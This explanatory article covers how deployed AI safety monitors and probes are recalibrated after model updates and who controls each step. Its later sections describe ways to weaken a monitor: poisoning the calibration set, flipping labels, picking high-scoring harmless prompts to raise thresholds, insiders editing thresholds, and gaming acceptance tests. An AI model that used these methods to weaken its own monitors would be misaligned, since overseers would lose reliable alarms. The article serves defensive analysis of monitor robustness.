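# Who controls the data used to recalibrate deployed AI safety monitors, and how it can be gamed

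## What a safety monitor is and what recalibration changes

A safety monitor scores the text that users send to a deployed AI model, the text the model produces, or the model's internal states, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. An alarm may block a reply or send the conversation to a slower, more accurate checker or a human reviewer. Companies that run large language models rely on monitors because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some of them.

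Engineers need examples to choose a sensible threshold for a monitor. They run a collection of prompts through it, look at the scores and pick the threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms. Someone has to repeat this when the model, its users or the policy on what counts as harmful changes. Recalibration means any change to a deployed monitor's threshold, score scale or weights that is computed from data, and the recalibration set is the collection of cases used to compute it. Recalibration can involve a developer (which makes the AI model), a vendor (which supplies the monitor) and a deployer (which runs both for its users), though one company may fill all three roles.

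### Two kinds of monitor

OpenAI offers developers a text classifier. A developer's software sends it a prompt or a reply, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm, together with a yes-or-no flag. According to OpenAI's guide, a reply that refuses a dangerous request can still trigger a flag because it discusses the danger.

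Some text classifiers are themselves language models, known as guard models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how such a model yields a score. The operator gives it the conversation and a list of forbidden content, and asks for the word "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing either word the guard model computes a raw value *z* for each, and the score is the share that falls to "unsafe":

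$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

An activation probe does not read words at all. While a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of one) into long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that has learnt to recognise harmful material in those numbers. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

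$$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b$$

Here the *h* are the activations, the *w* are weights fixed by training, and *b* is a constant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that probes need little extra compute because the language model has already computed its activations. A second language model that reads everything could double the compute. The paper's findings, from Google DeepMind, informed the probes that the company has deployed in Gemini, its public model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of monitor. A linear probe screens every exchange between user and model, and only the suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a text classifier.

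The difference between the two kinds matters for recalibration because a probe depends on the exact model whose activations it reads. If the developer updates that model, the same prompt produces different activations and so a different score, even though the probe hasn't changed. A text classifier gives the same prompt the same score before and after the update. Its scores on replies can change, but only because the replies themselves have changed.

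### Ranking and threshold

The table below shows made-up scores for nine prompts, five harmless and four harmful. The threshold is 3.0 throughout, and bold type marks the prompts that set off an alarm.

| Prompt | Kind | Score | Score plus 1 | Score minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| B | harmless | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| C | harmless | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| D | harmful | 2.1 | **3.1** | 1.1 |
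| E | harmless | 2.3 | **3.3** | 1.3 |
| F | harmful | **3.1** | **4.1** | 2.1 |
| G | harmless | **3.4** | **4.4** | 2.4 |
| H | harmful | **3.9** | **4.9** | 2.9 |
| I | harmful | **4.6** | **5.6** | **3.6** |
| False-positive rate | | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Detection rate | | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| AUROC | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The detection rate, often called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, so a detection rate means little without its corresponding false-positive rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) reports both. With a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, its probe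 caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the monitor ranks cases, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in all but three of them (D scores below E and G, and F scores below G), so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

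Adding 1 to every score changes none of the twenty comparisons, so AUROC stays at 0.85, but it moves D and E over the threshold and doubles the false-positive rate. Subtracting 1 removes the false alarm on G but loses two of the three detections. *proxymate* (2026) gives a short proof that any change that keeps the scores in order leaves AUROC the same, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that real model updates can shift a probe's scores in much this way. A deployer who tracks only AUROC will not notice the shift.

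A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have no usable threshold. Suppose that 5% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other harmless cases all score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a deployer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms must set the threshold above all the harmful cases, and so catches none of them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar case, with a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in the data it read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed.

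The rates also depend on whether one counts steps or tasks. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and checks ten steps per task will wrongly interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks if its errors are independent, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. Gao recommends setting the false-alarm budget for whatever unit an alarm interrupts.

### A threshold from 1,000 harmless prompts

Suppose a deployer wants a probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The deployer runs 1,000 prompts known to be harmless through the model, records the probe's score for each, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that exactly ten prompts reach it. Shire and Kim use this rule in part of their experiments. To handle ties, they define the threshold as the lowest score in the set that no more than 1% of the prompts reach. If the tenth and eleventh prompts have equal scores, more than ten prompts reach that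 score, so the threshold moves up to the next higher score in the set.

The scores of the other 990 prompts don't affect the threshold as long as they stay below it. About ten prompts at the top of the list determine how often the monitor raises an alarm, so a few wrong entries there can do great damage. The calculation also uses no harmful prompts, so it fixes the false-positive rate but not the detection rate. To measure the detection rate, a deployer needs a separate set of labelled harmful prompts.

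Even an honest set of 1,000 harmless prompts gives only an approximate result, because another 1,000 from the same source would have a slightly different top ten scores. The statistics of ranked samples, which Gao sets out for monitors, give the spread. If the prompts are independent draws from the traffic the monitor will face, then with the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true false-positive rate will lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. A deployer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1% must raise the threshold to about the fifth-highest score, and will catch fewer harmful prompts. With fewer than 299 harmless prompts, the deployer cannot reach that confidence with any threshold taken from the list.

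*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) chooses thresholds using conformal risk control, which keeps the false-alarm rate within its target on average over possible calibration sets. The paper's scores run the other way, from unsafe to safe, so the alarm sounds when a score falls below the threshold. For 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% target, the formula also sets the threshold at the tenth score from the unsafe end. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they all came from the same source. Whether this condition holds depends on who collected the prompts and how.

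### Threshold, score scale and weights

The smallest repair is a threshold re-set, which changes only the threshold. After a model update, the deployer runs the 1,000 stored prompts through the new model and uses the new tenth-highest score as the threshold. The deployer needs only harmless cases for this, but must have the prompts themselves because the old scores don't apply to the new model. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

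A deployer without a trusted harmless set can use unlabelled traffic instead. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one of their classifiers so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This in effect treats ordinary traffic as harmless. Shire and Kim test a variant they call quantile transfer. If 2% of a traffic sample reached the old threshold under the old model, the new threshold is set so that 2% of the same sample reaches it under the new model.

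A refit goes further and changes the score scale or the weights. Many probes standardise each activation before weighting it, by subtracting its average and dividing by its usual spread. An operator can keep the weights and re-estimate those averages and spreads on recent prompts, without labels. New averages shift every score by the same amount, as in the table. New spreads rescale some activations more than others, which can change how prompts rank by score. How well this method works depends on the mix of prompts. Shire and Kim found that it worked on the half-harmful, half-harmless set used to train the probe, but on traffic that was 1% harmful it left the false-positive rate at roughly five to twenty-four times its target.

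Changing the weights requires labelled examples of both harmful and harmless cases, because fitting adjusts the weights to score harmful cases higher than harmless ones. Shire and Kim fitted each of their probes on 3,200 labelled prompts, and Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled passages. The new weights produce scores on a new scale, so the threshold must then be reset. Changing the weights takes more work than resetting the threshold alone, but it can improve how the monitor ranks cases, which resetting the threshold cannot. Where the ranking mixes harmful and harmless cases, moving the threshold only trades missed detections against false alarms.

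None of these repairs changes the AI model. Retraining the model changes its behavior, and may be what makes recalibration necessary. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning often left probes misaligned with the activations they read, although the activations usually still contained the information the probes needed.

### The other meaning of "calibration"

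Statisticians also call a score calibrated when it can be read as a probability, so that eight in ten of the cases scoring 0.8 should be harmful. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores of this kind, which reflect how likely the content is to belong to a category. Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models by grouping predictions by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On prompts written to defeat safeguards, the model WildGuard had an average gap of 34.9 percentage points, but its yes-or-no decisions were good, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 92.8%.

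A monitor with inaccurate probabilities can still raise alarms at the right times, and accurate probabilities don't guarantee a well-placed threshold. But correcting the probabilities of a monitor already in use can change when it raises an alarm. Temperature scaling, one of the remedies Liu and colleagues tried, divides the raw values by a single number, usually to make the model less confident. This moves no score across 0.5, but a deployer whose threshold is 0.9 will see fewer alarms until someone lowers the threshold too.

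### Three ways for recalibration to fail

Whoever supplies the recalibration data influences how often the monitor raises an alarm. This can cause harm if the data is tampered with, unrepresentative, or chosen to reduce alarms.

Tampering is deliberate and unknown to the people running the recalibration. An attacker adds or alters data so that the resulting threshold or weights serve the attacker. Security researchers call this poisoning. Label flipping is poisoning that changes only the labels, for example by marking a harmful case as safe. The attacker might be a user whose prompts end up in the traffic sample, a supplier of the stored prompts, or an insider with access to the file. With the 1,000 prompts above, the obvious attack is to hide high-scoring harmful prompts among the harmless ones.

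Recalibration data can be unrepresentative even if nobody has tampered with it. A deployer may gather 1,000 real, correctly labelled, harmless prompts from a source that does not resemble the monitor's traffic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one pool of harmless prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another.

Someone entitled to recalibrate the monitor can also deliberately choose data that reduces alarms. A deployer or vendor tired of complaints about false alarms could fill the calibration set with harmless prompts that happen to score high, such as security engineers' questions about malware. This raises the tenth-highest score, and with it the alarm threshold, so the monitor raises fewer alarms, including fewer true ones. An inspector who checked each of the 1,000 entries would find nothing wrong with any of them,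 because every prompt is real and correctly labeled.

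## Why monitors have to be recalibrated where they are used

The case for letting deployers recalibrate their own monitors rests on four claims: models change while their monitors stay fixed, these changes shift the monitors' scores, nobody notices the damage without measuring again, and only the organisation running the system can measure it. If all four are true, the deployer has to recalibrate the monitors and therefore has to hold the data. There is good evidence that scores shift, at least for probes. Whether only the deployer can measure the damage depends on who hosts the model and who last changed it.

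### Models change under a fixed monitor

Deployers compress models to run on cheaper hardware, fine-tune them on their own examples, and replace them with the developer's next release. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each had at least two successors within months.

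There is less evidence that deployers leave the monitor unchanged when the model changes. Shire and Kim call this an assumption of their study and make no claim about any particular deployed system. The assumption is plausible where one team updates the model and another maintains the monitor, but less so at a company like Google, which builds both.

### How far updates move the scores

For *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse rather than ones that only sound dangerous. Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Five updates quantised the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. The other seven fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves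 the original weights unchanged. One of those seven used QLoRA, in which the add-on is trained on a quantised model. Duan read each model at six layers and trained five versions of each probe, which gave 2,520 usable combinations, or cells.

Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Quantisation caused big drops in 0.8% to 3.3% of cells, depending on the method, and fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%. About one in seven fine-tuned cells ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, compared with none of the 840 quantised cells. The rate also varied with the probe's task, with big drops in 57% of the personal-data cells but only 8% of the refusal cells. These percentages come from just two models, and largely the same cells failed under each fine-tuning method, so the 2,520 cells amount to far fewer independent tests.

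Duan's explanation is that quantisation is designed to preserve the model's outputs and so tends to preserve its activations too, whereas fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs.

Shire and Kim measured how each probe's alarm behaved after a model update. They set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and replaced the model with a later public version. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in all. The table shows five of these.

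| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
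| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the top row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average over many random splits of the prompts.) The detection rate also rose, as it did in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled, so those deployers would have faced more false alarms but would not have missed more harm. The bottom row is the dangerous case, because the monitor lost half its detections while its AUROC fell by less than 0.005.

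In the first half of the study, most updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cells. The second half mostly replaced one chat model with another or followed the later stages of a chat model's training, which is closer to what a deployer would do. There the rate doubled in two cells, fell to about a twentieth of its old value in one, and stayed within 25% of its old value in the other six. The two halves also used different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

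They also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, separately on general instructions and on data meant to make it safer. On a logarithmic scale, the error in the false-positive rate was more than five times as large after safety training as after general instruction training. Each result comes from a single training run, and one of the two safety datasets overlapped with the test prompts, but the other showed the same pattern. Making a model safer may therefore disrupt its monitor's calibration more than training it on general instructions does.

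### A shift and a stretch

Shire and Kim trace most of the movement to two numbers, the average of the harmless prompts' scores and their spread (the standard deviation). Call these μ₀ and σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The model takes each old score *x*, moves it to

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold.

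Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the average to 1, the same threshold flags about 9%. If it also widens the spread to 1.2, the threshold flags about 13%.

Shire and Kim fixed their criteria for this account before scoring the second half of their updates. The account came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, but many of those had barely changed, which made the test easy. It succeeded in 17 of the 22 that had moved, whereas the change in the average alone would have explained only nine. The calculation needs scores from after the update, so it can only explain changes that have already happened.

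### What shows without a new measurement

Duan describes stale probes as "invisible without remeasurement", and some obvious checks do miss them. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first half of Shire and Kim's study, a rule built from Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of those whose false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Comparing activations before and after the update is no more reliable. The two Llama models in the table scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

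Alarm counts can reveal the problem, though. A deployer whose monitor suddenly flags fifteen times as many harmless prompts will probably hear about it from users. If the monitor instead stops catching harmful prompts, the failure is more likely to go unnoticed, because no one complains and the deployer may think the drop in alarms means users are behaving better.

The deployer can measure again with little effort by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many reach the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, this caught 94% of the damaged combinations and cleared 89% of the undamaged ones. Duan also trained a predictor that estimates, before anyone tests the updated model, which probes are most likely to fail. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to check first, not to replace the check.

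### Two standards for a broken monitor

Shire and Kim count a cell as broken if its false-positive rate at the old threshold has at least doubled or halved. By that standard, 11 of their 18 cells are broken, while none is by Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim's standard is more useful to someone who has to respond to alarms, but the count of 11 is fragile. They chose the cut-offs after seeing their first results, and only six cells count as broken with a 5% target instead of 1%. Even at the 1% target, only two of the seven updates tested on one dataset moved the rate clearly beyond the sampling error of a threshold set on 1,000 prompts. Those two, the Mistral and Gemma updates at the top of the table, also count as broken by Shire and Kim's standard at both targets.

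The two studies also differ on how much fine-tuning harms the ranking. The median AUROC loss was 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. Shire and Kim cannot explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that Duan's probes read only the last token of a prompt and were trained on at most about 600 examples, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens and were trained on 3,200. When Shire and Kim tried probes that read only the last position, AUROC in one cell fell by 0.048, just short of Duan's cut-off, although the choice of layer could also change in that test.

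Duan's preferred repair, realignment, runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The old probe is then applied to the mapped activations. In Duan's repair test, 111 of 216 cells needed fixing, and realignment fixed them all. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. But the personal-data probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, recovered to within 0.01 of their original AUROC.

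Shire and Kim found that realignment did not reliably fix the alarm rate. With one way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another it did so in 13 of 27. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked much better. In the nine cells of the first half, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target without any new labels. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the stored prompts.

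A re-set doesn't change the ranking, so some detections may stay lost. After the worst Mistral update, the re-set probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before it. Duan's results suggest the loss can be larger. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the median harmfulness probe caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts after an update. A deployer should check the ranking as well as the false-positive rate, and rely on a re-set alone only if the ranking has held. Otherwise, the probe needs realigning or retraining first.

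### Who is able to measure

Measuring a probe's false-positive rate requires the updated model's activations and harmless prompts like those the monitor will receive. When a deployer fine-tunes an open model on its own servers, the deployer has both and the model's developer has neither. Fine-tuning also did the most damage of any kind of update in Duan's benchmark. When a developer hosts the model and sells access to it, the developer has the activations, which customers usually cannot see. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers could choose thresholds for their Gemini probes on their own validation data, as Kramár and colleagues describe.

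A developer with full access to the model can still get a particular deployer's alarm rate wrong. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases, although the model had not changed. This is a strong reason to measure the rate on the deployer's own traffic.

But the deployer may not have enough of it. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless cases needed to estimate a false-positive rate *p* to within a relative error *r*:

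$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 harmless cases, and a 0.1% rate takes about 64,000. A vendor that can pool harmless traffic from many customers will collect that many cases more easily than a small firm will.

The vendor and its customers can also split the work of recalibration. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020), a paper on malware detection, proposes that customers correct a detector using their own false alarms and send the altered detector back to the vendor, which calculates a new threshold. The customers keep their files private, and the vendor avoids shipping gigabytes of training data. But the new threshold then depends on the vendor's files, which may not resemble the customer's.

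### When freezing the monitor works

A frozen monitor is never recalibrated, so nobody can corrupt it through recalibration data. Freezing is easiest for a text classifier that reads only users' prompts.

Classifiers that read the model's replies are more likely to be affected by a change of model. Liu and colleagues found that guard models' accuracy varied with which language model had written the replies, and suggest that this is partly because the guards were trained on replies from a single model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines how often a guard model changes its verdict on a reply when retrieved documents accompany the user's question. Replies from gemma-7b-it produced the fewest changed verdicts with two versions of Llama Guard but the most with GPT-oss-20B, another guard model. A deployer who switches models may therefore need to retest a text monitor too.

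For probes, quantisation is the most promising case for freezing, since only 16 of Duan's 840 quantised cells had a big drop. But Duan did not report false-positive rates at the old threshold, so a quick check on stored prompts is still worthwhile. The evidence for reusing a probe's weights is better than the evidence for reusing its threshold. In Tsatsos, probes trained on base models and applied unchanged to their successors kept their AUROC to within about 0.05 or improved on it, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of that over-flagging may be unrelated to the update. In Shire and Kim's worst Mistral update, though, a frozen probe at one middle layer went from flagging 5.3% of safe but alarming-sounding prompts to flagging 48.0%.

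A probe can also be designed to keep working when the model changes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. To move the probe to a new model, an operator runs the anchors through that model once, without labels, and keeps the probe's weights unchanged. Such probes lost less AUROC than ordinary ones after updates. They also worked across unrelated models, though less accurately. On one safety dataset, the moved probes averaged an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for anchored probes trained directly on the new model. Some transfers failed even though the new model's activations still contained the relevant information. Someone must still choose and protect the anchors, because changing them changes the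 scores.

A frozen monitor cannot learn about new kinds of harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a text guard model in commercial use that its operators retrain when new threats appear. On one new category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the model originally scored 21.56 out of 100 and scored 98.98 after two rounds of retraining.

### When the developer or vendor can ship a new one

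A vendor can recalibrate each release before sending it out, so that customers can keep their existing thresholds. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, proposes a scale on which a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate in every release, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. After retraining the detector, the vendor runs a large set of harmless cases through it and fits a new conversion from raw scores to this scale.

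Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, using 139,315 legitimate transactions that were not used for fitting. The threshold meant to flag 1% of them flagged 1.023%, and the one meant to flag 0.1% flagged 0.1005%. Because these transactions came from the same dataset as the fitting data, the test shows that the conversion works when the customer's traffic matches the vendor's, but not how far the rate drifts when the two differ.

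To recalibrate a probe, the vendor also needs the exact model that the customer will run. This is straightforward for a developer that hosts its own model, and possible for an open model that deployers use as released. The developer of an open model could publish a new probe and threshold with each version, and deployers would only need to check the false-positive rate on their own prompts. But if a deployer fine-tunes the model, the published threshold was set for a different model, so the deployer must either give the vendor access to the altered model or do the recalibration itself.

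## Who controls each step of a recalibration

Several people usually share control over a recalibration. Even re-setting a threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts takes seven steps: setting the target rate, collecting the prompts, labeling them, filtering them, running the computation, accepting the result and keeping the record. Whoever performs a step has some power over how often the monitor raises an alarm.

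### Seven powers

The target rate can matter more than the data. A manager who cuts the false-positive target from 1% to 0.1% moves the threshold from the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores to the highest. The monitor then raises far fewer alerts, even though the prompts haven't changed.

Whoever collects the prompts chooses which users, languages and weeks they come from. Whoever labels them decides which ones count as harmless, usually by applying a written policy, so the policy's author shares that power.

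An engineer doing routine filtering, such as deleting duplicates, personal details and apparent mistakes, can also change the threshold. Suppose the engineer removes five of the ten highest-scoring prompts because they look suspicious. At most nine of the remaining 995 may now reach the threshold, so it drops to what was the fourteenth-highest score, and the monitor raises more alarms. This corrects an error if the five prompts were harmful, but if they were merely unusual, the engineer has thrown out the kind of harmless prompt that the monitor tends to flag.

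Running the computation leaves the least room for judgement, because anyone with the same prompts, model and code should get the same threshold. The person who accepts the result has much more discretion, because they choose which test the new threshold must pass and whether to try again after a failure. The record-keeper determines whether anyone can repeat the work a year later, because that requires the prompts and labels as well as the final threshold.

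### Three common arrangements

The table shows who typically holds each power. Contracts can change the details.

| Power | A developer monitors its own hosted model | A company runs an open-weight model with an off-the-shelf classifier | A company uses a vendor's monitor with an adjustable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the target rate | Developer | Company | Company, often starting from the vendor's default |
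| Collecting cases | Developer | Company, though the classifier's maker chose the original training data | Vendor for the weights and score scale, company for the threshold |
| Labelling | Developer | Company, under its own policy | Vendor under its policy, company for its own cases |
| Filtering | Developer | Company | Each filters its own cases |
| Running the computation | Developer | Company | Vendor refits, company re-sets the threshold |
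| Accepting the result | Developer | Company | Vendor for refits, company for the threshold |
| Keeping the record | Developer | Company, except for the classifier's original training | Each keeps part |

A developer that monitors its own model holds all seven powers, and its customers usually see only the refusals that result. A company that runs an open-weight model and its own copy of a classifier has almost as much freedom. It can move the threshold or retrain the classifier without telling the maker of the model or the maker of the classifier.

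When a vendor supplies the monitor, neither the vendor nor the customer controls the whole process. For instance, when OpenAI upgrades the model behind its moderation service, a customer's threshold of 0.8 can start flagging different content even though the customer has changed nothing.

### Less visible hands

Users influence a recalibration whenever a company samples its traffic or treats their feedback as labels. Because users complain about false alarms but not about missed harm, their feedback mostly supports raising the alarm threshold. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who expected most users to ignore automated surveys and only the unhappy ones to answer.

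The suppliers of public datasets also influence recalibration. When Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set a classifier's threshold on WildChat, the researchers who had assembled that collection of conversations affected the threshold without taking part in setting it. If several companies use the same dataset, its flaws affect all their monitors.

Insiders may not need to influence any of the official steps. An employee with write access to the prompt file can change its entries, and one with write access to the monitor's settings can type in a new threshold. An approval process protects the monitor only if nobody can make these changes without going through it.

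When an AI model labels the data, its supplier also gains influence, because a new version of the model may apply the same policy differently. The supplier may also have developed the monitored model, in which case it helps decide what its own model's monitor should catch.

### A maintenance loop, step by step

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a recalibration loop for companies that run their own copy of a safety classifier. They tested the full loop on Llama-Guard-3, which labels each pair of prompt and reply safe or unsafe. Two small probes read the classifier's internal state. One estimates how likely each "safe" verdict is to conflict with the company's written policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. When a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. The loop refits these two probes and leaves the classifier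 unchanged for as long as possible.

To simulate drift, the researchers mixed a new category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, into recorded traffic at a steadily rising rate. They ran 100 episodes, ten for each of ten categories. The loop repaired the system within its label budget in 79 episodes, and in 64 of those it succeeded on the first attempt. The simulations included no adversary, so they give no direct evidence of how well the loop would resist manipulation, but its design shows where someone could try to manipulate it.

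The loop starts with an alarm about the monitor itself. The system treats the first 2,000 items of traffic as normal, measures how often the probes flag a verdict as doubtful in them, and raises an alarm when the rate stays above that baseline. In a separate detection test, it raised an alarm in all 100 runs with drift, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift.

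Whoever chooses the "normal" traffic can weaken this step, because a sample that already contains a lot of harm makes more harm look ordinary. Something similar happened by accident when Sandoval and Topcu ran five chains of successive campaigns and added the latest category to the reference traffic after each repair. Two chains ended when a new campaign set off no alarm, although the same categories, fraud and material harm, had always set one off against clean traffic. By then, more than 40% of the reference traffic in both chains came from earlier campaigns. Without an alarm, nobody collected labels, so nobody could tell whether the missed campaigns were doing damage.

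After an alarm, the company gathers 300 fresh cases and labels them. In the study, the researchers knew how much of the new category to include because they had introduced it themselves. A real company would have to sample its recent traffic, and whoever drew the sample would decide how much of the new harm the probes learnt from. Whoever writes the policy also has influence at this stage. For example, the study's policy counted an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful.

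A single AI model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied all the labels by applying that policy. The probes learn to agree with the labeller, whether or not other people would. In one test of the same method on another classifier, WildGuard, the corrections raised agreement with GPT-5-Nano from 93.2% to 94.5% but lowered agreement with the dataset's human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%. (WildGuard had trained on part of that dataset, which may help to explain the high starting figure.)

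The refit is quick and needs no special hardware. It uses some of the new labels to fit the probes' weights and the rest to convert the probes' scores into probabilities. In the fine-tuning experiment, the refits also reused the original training cases, so an insider who could edit those cases could influence a refit without changing any new labels.

The refitted probes then face an acceptance test on another 300 labelled cases not used in the refit. They pass if the system's detection rate is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and its false-positive rate no more than 5 points above. This step is the easiest to get wrong, even when nobody is gaming it, because the detection rate measured on 300 cases has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. One of the test sets contained only 47 harmful cases, so each missed case lowered the measured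 detection rate by more than 2 points. In that episode the refitted probes failed on the 300 cases but passed on a larger set of 2,820.

A team that wants its repair to pass can therefore benefit from luck, especially since the loop allows up to four attempts. It could also choose easier test cases or widen the tolerance. A repair can also pass without improving detection. The detection rate rose in 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. In the 35 episodes where it did not rise, the old probes would also have met the detection requirement.

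In the chains, each accepted result also became the standard for the next test. The detection rate could therefore fall from 81% to 76%, then 71%, then 66%, and pass every test. Sandoval and Topcu don't report a decline like this, but the rule allows it. A company could prevent it by comparing each result with the original detection rate.

If four attempts fail, the loop stops and recommends fine-tuning the classifier. This happened in 21 episodes, each after using up 1,500 labels. Whoever sets the label budget affects how often this happens. When the researchers reran the episodes with all the labels their data could supply, repairs rose from 79 to 87. A manager who wants to avoid retraining can buy more labels or loosen the test. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier only once, and results on the larger test set suggested that this may not have been necessary.

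A customer who sees only a vendor's scores could not run the loop in this form, because the probes need the classifier's internal state. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the classifier's score, the probes caught fewer of the harmful cases the classifier had missed, in every combination of classifier and dataset.

### Who should have control

Deployers have a good claim to control recalibration because they have the traffic and know what they want to prohibit, while the maker of a general classifier cannot anticipate every customer's policy. On one dataset, Llama-Guard-3 agreed with the policy in Sandoval and Topcu's study 86.4% of the time as supplied and 92.6% after correction, though its false-positive rate also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0%. But deployers have a standing reason to prefer a monitor that flags less, because they handle the complaints and pay the reviewers when it raises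 false alarms, while the harm from a missed detection may fall on somebody else.

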